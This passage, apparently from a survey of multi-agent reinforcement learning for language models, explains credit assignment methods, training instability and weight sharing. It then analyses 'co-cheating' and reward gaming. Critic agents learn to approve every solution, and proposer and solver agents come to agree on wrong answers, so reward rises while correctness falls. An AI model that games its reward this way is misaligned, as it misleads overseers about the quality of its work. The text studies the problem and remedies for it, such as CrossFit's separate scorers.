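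Safety contests have the same loophole when an attacker's rewrite of a seed prompt changes whether it is harmful. In Self-RedTeam's experiment with a fixed defender, only about 60% of the attacker's prompts matched their seeds in this respect. Self-RedTeam classifies the rewritten prompt, so it rewards the defender for answering a harmful request that has become harmless. MAGIC's refusal reward, as written, depends on the seed, so a defender that correctly answers such a prompt loses reward for not refusing it, and the attacker gains the same amount without having found a weakness.

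## Dividing a team's reward and updating its members

In a contest, the result determines each side's reward, but a team earns one reward for a shared result, and the training program has to decide how much of it each member earned. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and few have studied it for teams of language models. Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reviewed work published up to July 2026 and found 56 methods designed mainly to assign credit, of which only four were for multi-agent systems.

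### One reward for everyone

The simplest rule gives every member the full reward, as in *Avalon-M1*. MAGRPO, a 2025 multi-agent version of GRPO, does the same and takes its baseline from a group of the team's attempts, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Every message in an attempt therefore has the same advantage.

This creates a free-rider problem, because when the team succeeds, the program rewards every member, including one that did nothing. Suppose a solver and a reviewer attempt a problem four times and succeed once. Under GRPO, everything they wrote in the successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.7, and everything they wrote in the other three has an advantage of about −0.6. If the reviewer wrote "Looks good" every time, the four updates to that phrase roughly cancel out. But if it happened to write "Well done" in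 the successful attempt instead, the update makes "Well done" more likely, even though the remark had no effect on the result.

Over many attempts such accidents average out, and remarks that really help become more likely. The shared reward therefore doesn't favour idleness, but it is a very noisy guide to what each agent should do. The noise grows with the team, because more of each agent's reward depends on what the others did. Zhang's review of orchestration traces lists free-riding as a problem that MAGRPO does not directly address.

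### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

A more precise reward compares the team with smaller versions of itself. Suppose agent A solves 0.4 of the problems alone, agent B solves 0.2 alone, and together they solve 0.9. The leave-one-out difference is the team's score minus its score without the agent:

$$\text{A: } 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7, \qquad \text{B: } 0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5.$$

These add up to 1.2, which is more than the team earned. Working together adds 0.3 to the sum of the agents' separate scores. That extra 0.3 disappears if either agent leaves, so leave-one-out credits each agent with the full 0.3.

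The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the total exactly. It averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join the team. A adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.7 if it joins second, while B adds 0.2 or 0.5:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7) = 0.55, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) = 0.35.$$

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value also differ when agents duplicate each other. If A and B each score 0.8 alone and the pair also scores 0.8, leave-one-out gives each zero credit because removing either one doesn't lower the team's score, while the Shapley value gives each 0.4.

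An exact Shapley calculation needs a score for every subset of the team. For ten agents that means 1,024 subsets, while leave-one-out needs only 11 scores. Leave-one-out is arguably the better training reward too, even though its shares don't add up. An agent cannot affect the score the team would have had without it, so it can raise its leave-one-out difference only by raising the team's score. A's Shapley value, by contrast, gives half its weight to how well A does alone. If A changed its habits so that it scored 0.6 alone but the pair scored only 0.8, the team would do worse and A's leave-one-out difference would fall from 0.7 to 0.6, but its Shapley value would rise from 0.55 to 0.60.

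### Removing an agent from a long exchange

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) applied leave-one-out to a pair of agents. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. For every joint attempt, the Solver also answers the question without the Thinker. The Thinker's credit is 1 if the pair is right and the Solver alone is wrong, 0 if both results are the same, and −1 if the pair is wrong and the Solver alone is right. The method, CCPO, cannot remove the Solver in the same way because no answer would remain, so the Solver's reward combines the pair's score with its own solo score. The pair's score counts for more when the Thinker has helped in the past.

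On MATH-500, CCPO beat the shared reward with all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. The largest gain was with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 77.6% instead of 75.4%, a difference of 11 questions out of 500. On AMC23, a 40-question competition set, the same model scored 45.0% with CCPO and 57.5% with the shared reward, a difference of five questions. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra compute for the Solver's solo answers, so the evidence for an advantage is weak.

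Li and colleagues also prove that subtracting the solo score leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged and can make it less noisy. They compare this with using a shared reward that has no baseline. GRPO, the method CCPO was tested against, already subtracts the group's mean, so the proof does not establish that CCPO is less noisy than GRPO.

A second method in the same paper, SEPO, has the agents rate themselves and each other. A program first checks the final answer and gives both agents +1 or −1. The ratings then shift each agent's reward by less than 0.2, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one. But when every sampled answer to a question is right, the +1 cancels out of the advantage. The ratings alone then determine which outputs the update reinforces, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies their effect. SEPO's results were also mixed. With Olmo 3 7B, SEPO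 and the shared reward both scored 87.0% on MATH-500, while CCPO scored 84.4%.

Larger teams need a way to credit each worker. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, in which a planner assigns subtasks to workers that search the web or run code. The planner and workers all use the same model. To calculate a worker's credit after an attempt, the program hides that worker's report, has the planner finish again without it, and takes the difference between the two results. Although SHARP's name refers to the Shapley value, this is a leave-one-out calculation.

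In one published example, the question was what share of the world's Jews were Ashkenazim, the largest group, in 1931. With the worker's report, the planner answered 92%, which was correct. Without it, the planner answered 85% from memory, so the worker earned full credit. But even an exact credit calculation carries over mistakes in the final reward, as probably happened in a second example. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781, and the worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist. Without that report, the planner linked Thomas Jefferson to the later Democratic-Republicans. The paper classes the worker as harmful, presumably because the answer key named a party.

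The planner's credit is based on the average of its workers' positive credits, so it earns most when its answer would have failed without them. This gives it some incentive to rely on workers even for information it could provide itself. The planner also receives a reward for the right answer, which all the agents share.

With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.6 on four search benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for MATPO, a planner–worker method that uses only a shared reward. The paper's headline improvements of 23.66% and 14.05% are relative to the averages of several baselines, some of them untrained. SHARP led MATPO by 3.8 points on MuSiQue, the source of the training questions, but by only 0.2 on FRAMES. Calculating credit for every worker nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

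Measuring each worker's credit also shows that most workers contribute little. Under SHARP, the share of workers that turned a failure into a success rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the share that turned a success into a failure fell from 5.5% to 4.4%. The remaining 83% did not change the result.

### Replacing a single message

Leave-one-out measures the value of having an agent present, but it doesn't show which of the agent's possible messages training should encourage. C3, the method in *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), therefore keeps the agent and replaces one message. It returns to the point where the agent wrote the message, samples alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one.

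Suppose a Reasoner writes two plans for the same problem, and an Actor writes four solutions to each. The first plan leads to three correct solutions and the second to one. The plans' average rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, so the first has an advantage of +0.5 and the second −0.5. C3 then compares each solution with the other three written from the same plan. Under the first plan, a correct solution has an advantage of $1 - \tfrac{2}{3} = +\tfrac{1}{3}$ and the wrong one has $0 - 1 = -1$. This takes ten messages, whereas eight separate attempts, each with its own plan, would take 16.

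Chen and colleagues describe leave-one-out credit as biased, because removing a message also changes what every later agent reads. This is compatible with the proof for CCPO, because the two results concern different quantities. Removal shifts the credit of all the alternatives at a given point by the same amount. The resulting credit is a poor estimate of what a message was worth, but the shift preserves the ranking of the alternatives and leaves the average update unchanged. The shift matters for comparing credit between agents, and it can add noise to training.

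A two-agent team on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 averaged 82.8% on MATH-500 over five random seeds when trained with C3, 74.5% with MAGRPO and 69.3% with MAPPO, which trains a separate network to predict rewards. On GSM8K, C3 and MAGRPO both scored 93.4%. These tests limited each output to 512 tokens, so some of the MATH-500 gain may reflect shorter solutions. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one training run per method, C3 gained 2.3 points over the starting model across four benchmarks and MAPPO gained 1.2. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO.

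The measured credit becomes unreliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues took four alternatives for a team's first message, continued each one four times, and checked whether the ranking from half of the continuations matched the ranking from the other half. The rank correlation was 0.64 for two agents, 0.16 for three and 0.01 for ten. The estimates were twice as noisy with ten agents as with two, but the correlation fell mainly because the first message had almost no effect on a ten-agent team's result. By the paper's formula, matching the two-agent reliability with ten agents would take roughly a hundred continuations of each alternative in each half, instead of two.

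C3 also requires that the program can restore everything that affects what happens next. That is easy when agents only exchange text and harder when one of them has edited a database or booked a flight. Zhang proves that a text record alone may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent uses a search engine on half its tasks and a calculator on the rest, its choice depends on something the record omits, and it always succeeds. If searching would have worked on every task, but the calculator only on those where the agent used it, then choosing search raises the average reward by 0.5 compared with choosing the calculator. If the reverse is true, choosing search lowers it by 0.5, but the records are the same in both cases.

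A test that needs less compute can at least show, after training, where the benefit lies. In *TeamGym* (2026), participants hold different pieces of the information needed for a decision, and one shared policy writes their messages and makes the final choice. The researchers gave transcripts from before and after training to the same decision-maker. With the later transcripts, it scored 12.6 points higher on a financial benchmark, and the share of the participants' information that appeared in the transcripts rose by 15.9 points. Using the trained model for the final decision brought no statistically significant improvement, so the agents in that team had mainly learned to share what they knew.

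### Comparing each role with itself

Even when the rewards are right, a baseline pooled across roles can distort the updates. Suppose a team has two roles that produce equally many outputs, and one averages a reward of 0.9 while the other averages 0.3. The pooled baseline is 0.6, so an output from the first role that scores 0.8 has an advantage of +0.2, although it is worse than usual for that role. With the role's own baseline, the advantage is −0.1. SPIRAL solves the same problem by using a separate baseline for each of the two seats in a game.

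Roles can have different averages even under a shared reward, because they don't all take part in the same attempts. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, trained a team in which a verifier calls a search agent only when the evidence seems insufficient. The search agent may therefore see more of the attempts that fail. They calculate that a pooled baseline multiplies the typical squared size of an agent's update by about

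$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards that agent $k$ receives, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are those of the whole group.

Suppose seven of eight attempts at one question succeed without the search agent, and the eighth calls it once and fails. The group's mean reward is 0.875 and its variance is 0.109, so the factor is $0.875^2 / 0.109 = 7$. The search agent's only output gets an advantage of about −2.6, even if the question was unclear and the search was sensible. Dr. MAS uses $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ instead. Because there is no other search to compare this one with, it doesn't update the search agent.

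The table gives average accuracy. The mathematics team has a solver and a verifier, and the search team has a verifier, a search agent and an agent that writes the answer.

| Task and model | One agent, GRPO | Shared weights, GRPO | Shared weights, Dr. MAS | Separate weights, GRPO | Separate weights, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
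| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Dr. MAS beat ordinary GRPO in all eight team comparisons. The abstract reports gains of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search. These are relative increases, equal to 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Most of the search gain comes from one failed run with ordinary GRPO, in which the 7-billion-parameter team with separate weights learned to stop calling its search agent and its accuracy fell to 28.0%. Dr. MAS gained an average of 1.8 points in the other three search comparisons, so its main benefit for search may be preventing occasional failures like this.

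CoMAS could not use GRPO because messages in a discussion rarely share a prompt, and separate baselines do not solve this problem. By the second turn, a programmer's prompt contains its earlier code and a tester's comments. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AT-GRPO, which creates comparable outputs by sampling four from the same prompt for each agent at every turn. It scores them immediately, uses the differences in score to update the agent, and continues with the best output.

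Each agent's reward is the sum of the team's reward and a reward for its own job. In programming, the team's reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The tester's own reward is the share of its tests that a known correct solution passes. A tester could earn all of its own reward with tests so weak that any program would pass them, so this reward discourages wrong tests without encouraging useful ones.

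The next table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B on two planning tasks (pushing boxes in Sokoban and finding routes on a grid in Plan-Path), two programming benchmarks and a mathematics competition.

| System | Sokoban | Plan-Path | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, untrained | 9.0 | 12.0 | 15.8 | 22.8 | 18.3 |
| One agent, GRPO | 14.0 | 47.0 | 12.1 | 25.7 | 18.3 |
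| Team, untrained | 16.0 | 71.0 | 17.6 | 28.0 | 36.6 |
| Team, GRPO | 30.0 | 96.0 | 10.3 | 24.2 | 33.3 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, shared weights | 96.0 | 93.0 | 18.1 | 30.3 | 50.0 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, separate weights | 98.0 | 96.0 | 18.1 | 33.1 | 57.0 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the team's improvement in planning over a single agent trained with GRPO. Much of the difference may come from tools, because the planning and mathematics teams include an agent that uses them and the single agent has none. The untrained team already solved 71% of the Plan-Path problems, and ordinary GRPO was enough to raise that to 96%.

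Ordinary GRPO made the same team worse on both programming benchmarks and in mathematics, probably because it compared outputs written in different situations. AT-GRPO avoided these losses and raised the Sokoban score from 30% to at least 96%, but on CodeContests it scored only half a point more than the untrained team.

Extra turns alone could also help a team, so one baseline in *MAS-OPD* (2026) is a single agent that repeatedly revises its own work. Zhao and colleagues tested such an agent on programming and mathematics, and it did no better than an agent that answered once.

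AT-GRPO and C3 both compare messages written in the same situation, but they score them at different times. AT-GRPO rewards the message that scores best immediately, so it may pass over one that would lead to a better result two turns later. C3 follows every alternative to the end of the task, which takes more computation when many agents have yet to act.

### When everyone learns at once

Each agent's update assumes that the other agents will go on behaving as they did in the last batch. If they all learn at once, that assumption is wrong. A simple game shows the consequence. One player chooses a number $x$ and tries to make the product $xy$ small, while the other chooses $y$ and tries to make it large. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. With a step size of 0.1, simultaneous gradient updates give

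$$x' = x - 0.1y, \qquad y' = y + 0.1x,$$

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = 1.01\,(x^2 + y^2).$$

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and end each lap about 37% further from it. Each player improves against the opponent it has just met, but their combined updates move them away from the equilibrium.

Alternating updates stop the outward spiral. If the second player responds to the first player's new $x$, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 - 0.1xy$ stays constant. The players still circle the equilibrium forever, but they stay within a fixed distance of it, and their average position over many laps approaches it.

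Another remedy is to train against past opponents as well as the latest one. In rock–paper–scissors, a player who trains only against the opponent's current favourite move cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Against an equal mix of all three, every move earns zero on average, so none is better than the others. In two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of moves, if both players always choose the best response to the mix of their opponent's past moves, their own mixes approach equilibrium, although their latest moves may keep changing. For language models, this takes storage for earlier versions and computing time to run them.

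Teammates can also disrupt each other's learning. Suppose two agents contribute amounts $x$ and $y$ to a job that needs a total of 1, and both receive the reward $-(x+y-1)^2$. They start at zero with a step size of 0.5. If only one agent updates, it moves to 1 and the job is done. If both update together, each moves to 1 and the total is 2. On the next step both return to zero, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Using a smaller step size or updating one agent at a time would fix this example.

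Li and colleagues give a more general argument for updating agents one at a time. While the other agents stay fixed, the agent being updated faces a stable problem. If each update is small enough and brings a large enough expected improvement, the team's true average reward cannot fall, and because that reward has a maximum, it must settle at some value over many turns. They present this as an idealised result, since clipping an update, as GRPO does, doesn't guarantee that it is small enough. The argument also requires a shared goal. In a contest, one player's update raises the same number that the other's lowers, so that number isn't guaranteed to settle.

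### One set of weights or several

Agents that share weights cannot take turns in this way, because an update for one role changes them all. But sharing lets each role learn from the others' experience and requires only one model in memory. Separate weights let roles specialise and let a team combine models from different developers, as the mixed pair in CoMAS did.

Whether shared or separate weights work better depends on how similar the roles are. Zhao and colleagues found separate weights better for programming, where writing code differs from writing tests. With Qwen3-1.7B, their results imply an average advantage of 2.4 points across three benchmarks, although the paper's text gives 3.05. On the mathematics problems in OlympiadBench, shared weights scored 39.6% and separate weights 35.2%. Both roles have to reason about mathematics, so each can benefit from the other's examples.

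In Feng and colleagues' experiments, separate weights did better than shared weights in three of the four settings under Dr. MAS. But the one collapse under ordinary GRPO happened with separate weights, while the same team with shared weights scored 41.5%. A shared model may be less likely to collapse because updates for the other roles dilute a bad run of updates for one role.

Specialisation also makes agents harder to replace. On Plan-Path, two 1.7-billion-parameter agents that trained together with separate weights succeeded 96% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues swapped their roles, success fell to 6%. Agents that each trained alone reached only 16% when combined. Most of the team's ability therefore came from how the two agents had adapted to each other, so a developer who updated only one could lose much of it.

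Freezing some of the agents, as Moonshot did with the sub-agents in Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm, avoids both the problem of training alongside changing teammates and the need to divide credit. The orchestrator could learn which tasks to delegate and how to describe them, but the sub-agents could not learn to write more useful reports. Freezing is most attractive when the sub-agents are already competent and their work is easy to check. If their mistakes limit the team's performance, the orchestrator can only learn to work around them.

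### Training one model on the team's transcripts

Another option is to run a team without training it, select its best attempts, and train a single model to imitate everything the members wrote in them. Chain-of-Agents (2025), as described in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), turned transcripts from leading multi-agent systems into training examples for one model, then trained that model further with reinforcement learning. MASS, the system in Lee, Xu and colleagues' *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), used transcripts that the model had produced itself.

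MASS uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, in every role. For each of a small set of research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, the model writes a plan for a team, listing the agents, their working order and what each must report back. Copies of the model carry out the plan, and another copy compares the result with the best so far and suggests changes. After this search, the team attempts each task 18 times with the best plan. The model ranks the results in a tournament, and the program keeps up to 15 transcripts per task for training. It removes the plan from the training prompts, so the model has to learn to organise the work without being told how.

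The first cycle used 119 transcripts from eight tasks. Lee and colleagues then repeated the process with the improved model. The table compares the original model with the model after two cycles. The first four benchmarks test research and data analysis, and Terminal-Bench tests command-line work.

| Benchmark | Before | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 28.8 | 31.7 |
| MLR-Bench | 1.58 | 2.40 |
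| AstaBench | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| DSBench | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.3 | 35.2 |

The changes on DSBench and Terminal-Bench are about the size of the variation between repeated trials. The paper's main result is that the model's score per output token rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on the first four benchmarks. On DSBench the score rose by only 2%, so nearly all of the gain in score per token must have come from shorter outputs. On three new research tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the trained model's work to the original's in 69.9% of judgments, excluding ties.

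Lee and colleagues also tested whether a model learns more from team transcripts than from transcripts of one agent working alone. A model trained on team transcripts beat the original model in 68.3% of judgments. A model trained on single-agent transcripts beat it in 64.0%, despite processing about 1.4 times as many training tokens. Lee and colleagues suggest that team transcripts separate planning from carrying out a task, which makes each easier to learn.

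Outside judges also preferred the team transcripts to the single-agent ones 85% of the time, and the teams had generated about 2.4 times as many tokens on average. Better examples could explain the 4.3-point difference even if the division of labour had no special benefit. The models had also trained on four of the five tasks in this comparison, so it provides little evidence of how well what they learned transfers to other tasks.

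Imitation avoids the problem of agents changing at the same time, since the team's weights stay fixed while it works, but agents can still free-ride. MASS ranks whole attempts and trains on nearly everything in the best ones, so a useless report in a successful attempt becomes an example to copy. A credit method such as C3 could filter those messages out, but it needs a trustworthy final score, and the ranking in MASS comes from the same model that did the work.

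## When agents come to agree on wrong answers

A group of agents that scores its own work can earn more reward without getting more answers right. In the version of CoMAS without a scorer, critics earned rewards for agreeing with one another and came to approve every solution. Agents that review each other's work over a long period can also gradually start approving it without the required evidence. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced this by rewarding agents for the evidence behind their verdicts. A proposer and a solver can have a similar problem even though neither is rewarded for approval. The proposer writes a wrong answer, the solver learns it, and the training program counts their agreement as success.

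### How a mistake becomes a reward

In Dr. Zero, the proposer writes questions and answers from documents, and its difficulty reward is highest when exactly one of the solver's five attempts matches the proposer's answer. Suppose a document says that a bridge was finished in 1929 and opened in 1931. The proposer asks when the bridge opened and mistakenly gives 1929 as the answer. If the solver answers 1931 all five times, no attempt matches, so the proposer gets no difficulty reward and the solver learns nothing from the question.

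If one of the five attempts makes the same mistake, the proposer earns the maximum reward, and training on the question makes the solver more likely to answer 1929. In the next round, the proposer writes another question from the same article, asking how old the bridge was when it closed in 1990. Counting from 1929, it gives the answer as 61 instead of 59. The solver has partly learned the wrong date, so some of its attempts also arrive at 61. The program counts each match as a success, and the proposer becomes more likely to write questions like this.

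*False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *co-cheating* to describe how the proposer and solver increasingly agree on wrong answers, so reward rises without a matching rise in correctness. The term does not imply that the agents intend to cheat.

### An audit of Dr. Zero

Chen and colleagues ran Dr. Zero with the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 for three rounds, each with 18 updates to the proposer and 25 to the solver. At every update, they saved the source documents, the proposer's answers and the solver's five answers to each question. After training, GPT-6 Astra built a reference answer from the evidence in each document and judged the saved answers against it. It reached a verdict in about 86% of cases. Its verdicts never affected the training, so the agents could not learn to satisfy it.

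The audit uses five measures:

- Agreement, $A$, is the share of the solver's answers that match the proposer's answer, or label. The training program sees only this.
- Label truth, $T_P$, is the share of labels that are correct.
- Solver truth, $T_S$, is the share of the solver's answers that are correct.
- False agreement, $F$, is the share of the solver's answers that match a wrong label.
- Lost credit, $L$, is the share of the solver's answers that are correct but earn nothing because the label is wrong.

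The table applies these measures to five answers about when the bridge opened, first with a correct label and then with a wrong one.

| Solver's answer | Label is 1931 (correct) | Label is 1929 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | True agreement | Lost credit |
| 1931 | True agreement | Lost credit |
| 1929 | Wrong, no match | False agreement |
| 1929 | Wrong, no match | False agreement |
| 1924 | Wrong, no match | Wrong, no match |

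Two of the five answers match in either case, so the proposer earns a difficulty reward of 0.75 both times. But training reinforces 1931 with the correct label and 1929 with the wrong one. Removing false agreement and restoring lost credit gives the share of answers that are actually correct:

$$T_S = A - F + L.$$

With the wrong label, agreement is 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.4. This equals solver truth even though every rewarded answer is wrong, so the audit has to count false agreement and lost credit separately. If further training leads the solver to answer 1929 four times and 1931 once, agreement doubles to 0.8 while solver truth falls to 0.2.

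The audit found a milder version of this pattern. Between the first and third rounds, average false agreement rose from 0.4% to 6.1% with the smaller model and from 0.3% to 8.8% with the larger one. Lost credit fell over the same period. By the third round, agreement was 71.0% with the smaller model, but only 66.9% of the solver's answers were correct. With the larger model, the figures were 75.2% and 68.9%.

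About 9% of the matches that the training program counted as successes were therefore wrong for the smaller model, and 12% for the larger one. When the label was wrong, the solver repeated it at least three times as often as it gave the correct answer. Chen and colleagues note that harder questions could explain a fall in correctness, but not the growing agreement on the same wrong answers.

The auditor is also a language model, so it may miss errors that it shares with the agents. A developer who looked only at rewards and ordinary benchmark scores would have seen little sign of trouble, because both rose. Over the three rounds, the smaller solver's average on seven search benchmarks rose from 38.4% to 40.0%, and the larger one's from 40.9% to 42.8%.

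### Asking the same model again

An obvious remedy is to check each answer before the solver trains on it. Chen and colleagues had the same model answer every question six times, three times with the source document and three times without. They kept a question only if at least two answers in each set agreed and the two majority answers matched. The majority answer then replaced the proposer's answer.

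False agreement fell only slightly, from 6.1% to 5.7% with the smaller model and from 8.8% to 7.2% with the larger one. The share of correct labels in the third round stayed at 74.7% with the smaller model and rose from 73.7% to 77.0% with the larger one.

The checks would have worked much better if the six answers had been independent. Suppose each answer has a 25% chance of being wrong. A majority of three would then be wrong at most 16% of the time, and both majorities at most 2.4%. At most about 3% of the accepted labels would be wrong, whereas the audit found 25% with the smaller model. The six answers evidently share many of their errors, so asking again mostly produces the same mistakes.

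Checking also leaves the feedback loop in place. If a wrong label passes the check, the solver can still learn it and later repeat it when answering another question from the same document.

### Changing who scores the questions

CrossFit, the main remedy in the paper, breaks this loop by changing which solver determines the proposer's reward. It divides the source documents into two halves and trains an extra solver on the questions from each. Each extra solver then scores new questions from the other half, so it never scores a question from a document whose labels it trained on. The proposer's reward formula stays the same, and the main solver, which developers would use, still trains on questions from both halves.

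In the bridge example, the main solver may still learn the wrong opening date. But the solver that scores the question about the bridge's age has not trained on that article, so it is less likely to answer 61. The proposer then has less to gain from repeating its mistake.

The table compares the remedies after three rounds. Each cell lists the figure for the 4-billion-parameter model first, then the figure for the 9-billion-parameter model. Search accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks, and GPU-hours include time the reserved processors spent idle.

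| Training | Correct labels (%) | False agreement (%) | Search accuracy (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 74.7 / 73.7 | 6.1 / 8.8 | 40.0 / 42.8 | 379 / 476 |
| Repeated checking | 74.7 / 77.0 | 5.7 / 7.2 | 40.7 / 43.6 | 719 / 903 |
| CrossFit | 81.9 / 85.1 | 3.0 / 3.7 | 48.8 / 51.2 | 650 / 854 |
| Both | 84.3 / 87.8 | 2.0 / 1.7 | 49.1 / 51.5 | 990 / 1,281 |

CrossFit raised average search accuracy by 8.8 points with the smaller model and 8.4 with the larger one. Adding repeated checking lowered false agreement further but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. CrossFit's lead over Dr. Zero grew during training, from just over four points after the second round, when the extra solvers first affected the proposer's rewards, to roughly double that after the third.

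Label accuracy alone does not easily explain such a large improvement. Search-R1, which trains on questions and answers written by people, scored only 40.1% and 43.4% with the same two models, although its labels were presumably more accurate than CrossFit's. Part of CrossFit's advantage may therefore come from its questions. If false agreement no longer makes a badly answered question look like a hard one, the proposer has a stronger incentive to write questions that really are hard.

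The improvement appeared on every benchmark with both models, and a difference of more than eight points over 1,325 questions is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. But Chen and colleagues report no repeated training runs for this comparison, so it is unclear how much the result would vary from run to run.

### Why a separate scorer is not enough

CrossFit both divides the documents and adds solvers, so the added solvers alone might have caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues tested this by having different solvers answer the same 3,000 saved questions, with the same labels, so any differences in false agreement had to come from the solvers.

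| Solver that scores the question | False agreement, 4B (%) | False agreement, 9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main solver | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Separate solver, trained on all documents | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Separate solver, trained on the same documents as the question | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Separate solver, questions divided at random | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Separate solver, trained on the other half of the documents | 0.4 | 0.1 |

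A separate solver trained on the same data learns the same wrong answers, so having its own weights makes little difference. Dividing the questions at random helps only slightly, because two questions about the bridge can end up in different halves, and the solver that scores one may have learned the wrong date from the other. Keeping all questions from the same document in one half prevents this.

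The extra solvers did not need much training. With half as many updates, false agreement on the saved questions was 0.5% and 0.2%, and the added compute for a full training run fell from 72–79% to 36–40%.

False agreement was higher in the live CrossFit runs, at 3.0% and 3.7%, than on the saved questions. This may be because the proposer keeps learning in a live run and can move toward mistakes that both extra solvers make.

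Some of those mistakes may come from pretraining. If many web pages give 1929 as the year the bridge opened, the original model may have learned that date. The proposer and both extra solvers start from that model, so all three can give the same wrong answer before self-play begins. Dividing the documents cannot remove this error. Related documents cause a similar problem, because if each half includes an article about the bridge with the same mistake, both extra solvers can learn it.

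Using models from different developers might reduce these shared errors, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. Another option is to check the evidence for each task, as *SearchMaster* (2026) does with a verifier during self-play. Its 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agent improved from 38.2% to 51.5% on six search benchmarks.

### Falling label accuracy in R-Zero

R-Zero uses no source documents and takes its labels from the solver's own majority vote. Its filter keeps only questions with 30% to 70% agreement, so when a label is wrong, at least 30% of the solver's answers already match it.

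Huang and colleagues estimated the accuracy of these labels with Qwen3-4B-Base by sampling 200 questions from each of three rounds and treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. Label accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. If 37% of the third-round labels were wrong and 30% to 70% of the solver's answers matched each one, false agreement in that round was 11% to 26%. This is higher than in Dr. Zero, although the two systems worked on different tasks and the estimates used different reference models.

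Later papers repeat the fall in accuracy from 79% to 63%, but those figures depend on GPT-4o's reference answers being correct. When Huang and colleagues used Gemini's answers instead, they estimated accuracy at 71.0%, 56.2% and 48.8% for the same three rounds, and 42.2% for a fourth. Both sets of estimates show a large decline, but they differ by 14 points in the third round, so the true accuracy is uncertain.

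One cause is that the questions became harder. The first-round solver answered 59% of first-round questions correctly but only 47% of third-round questions. The proposer's reward also favours questions the solver answers inconsistently, and a majority vote is unreliable on these.

Sharing weights between the question writer and the solver made the labels worse. When one model did both jobs, label accuracy, measured against Gemini's answers, fell from 63.4% in the first round to 32.6% in the third. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident when it solves problems it wrote.

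Other systems that rely on voting have similar problems. In *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026) had people check answers to 500 generated questions about images. Of the answers kept by majority vote, 24% were wrong, as were 18% of those kept by a model acting as judge.

Their own method has the model list what an image contains. A fixed program then writes a question from the list and calculates the answer, and the model checks each fact that the program used. Only about 6% of these answers were wrong, but the method kept 76% of the questions, while voting kept 92%. The same model describes the image and checks the facts, so it can still repeat a visual mistake. But it judges only one short claim at a time, and it cannot introduce a calculation error into the answer.

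### Rising label accuracy in EasyRL

EasyRL, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), seems to show the opposite trend. It starts with 2,000 easy mathematics problems with known answers and a fixed pool of 18,000 harder ones whose answers it hides from the model. The model trains on the easy problems, then answers every problem in the pool twice. If the two answers match, the problem enters the training set with that answer as its label. If they differ, the model reviews them and proposes a final answer. The program accepts the 30% of these cases with the least uncertainty and leaves the rest for the next round.

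The accuracy of the model's labels on the full pool rose over three rounds, from 31.9% to 38.3% with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 41.1% to 46.5% with the 7-billion-parameter version. But the accuracy of the labels it added to the training set fell over the same rounds, from 31.9% to 24.7% and then 13.8% with the smaller model, and from 41.1% to 29.5% and then 14.1% with the larger one.

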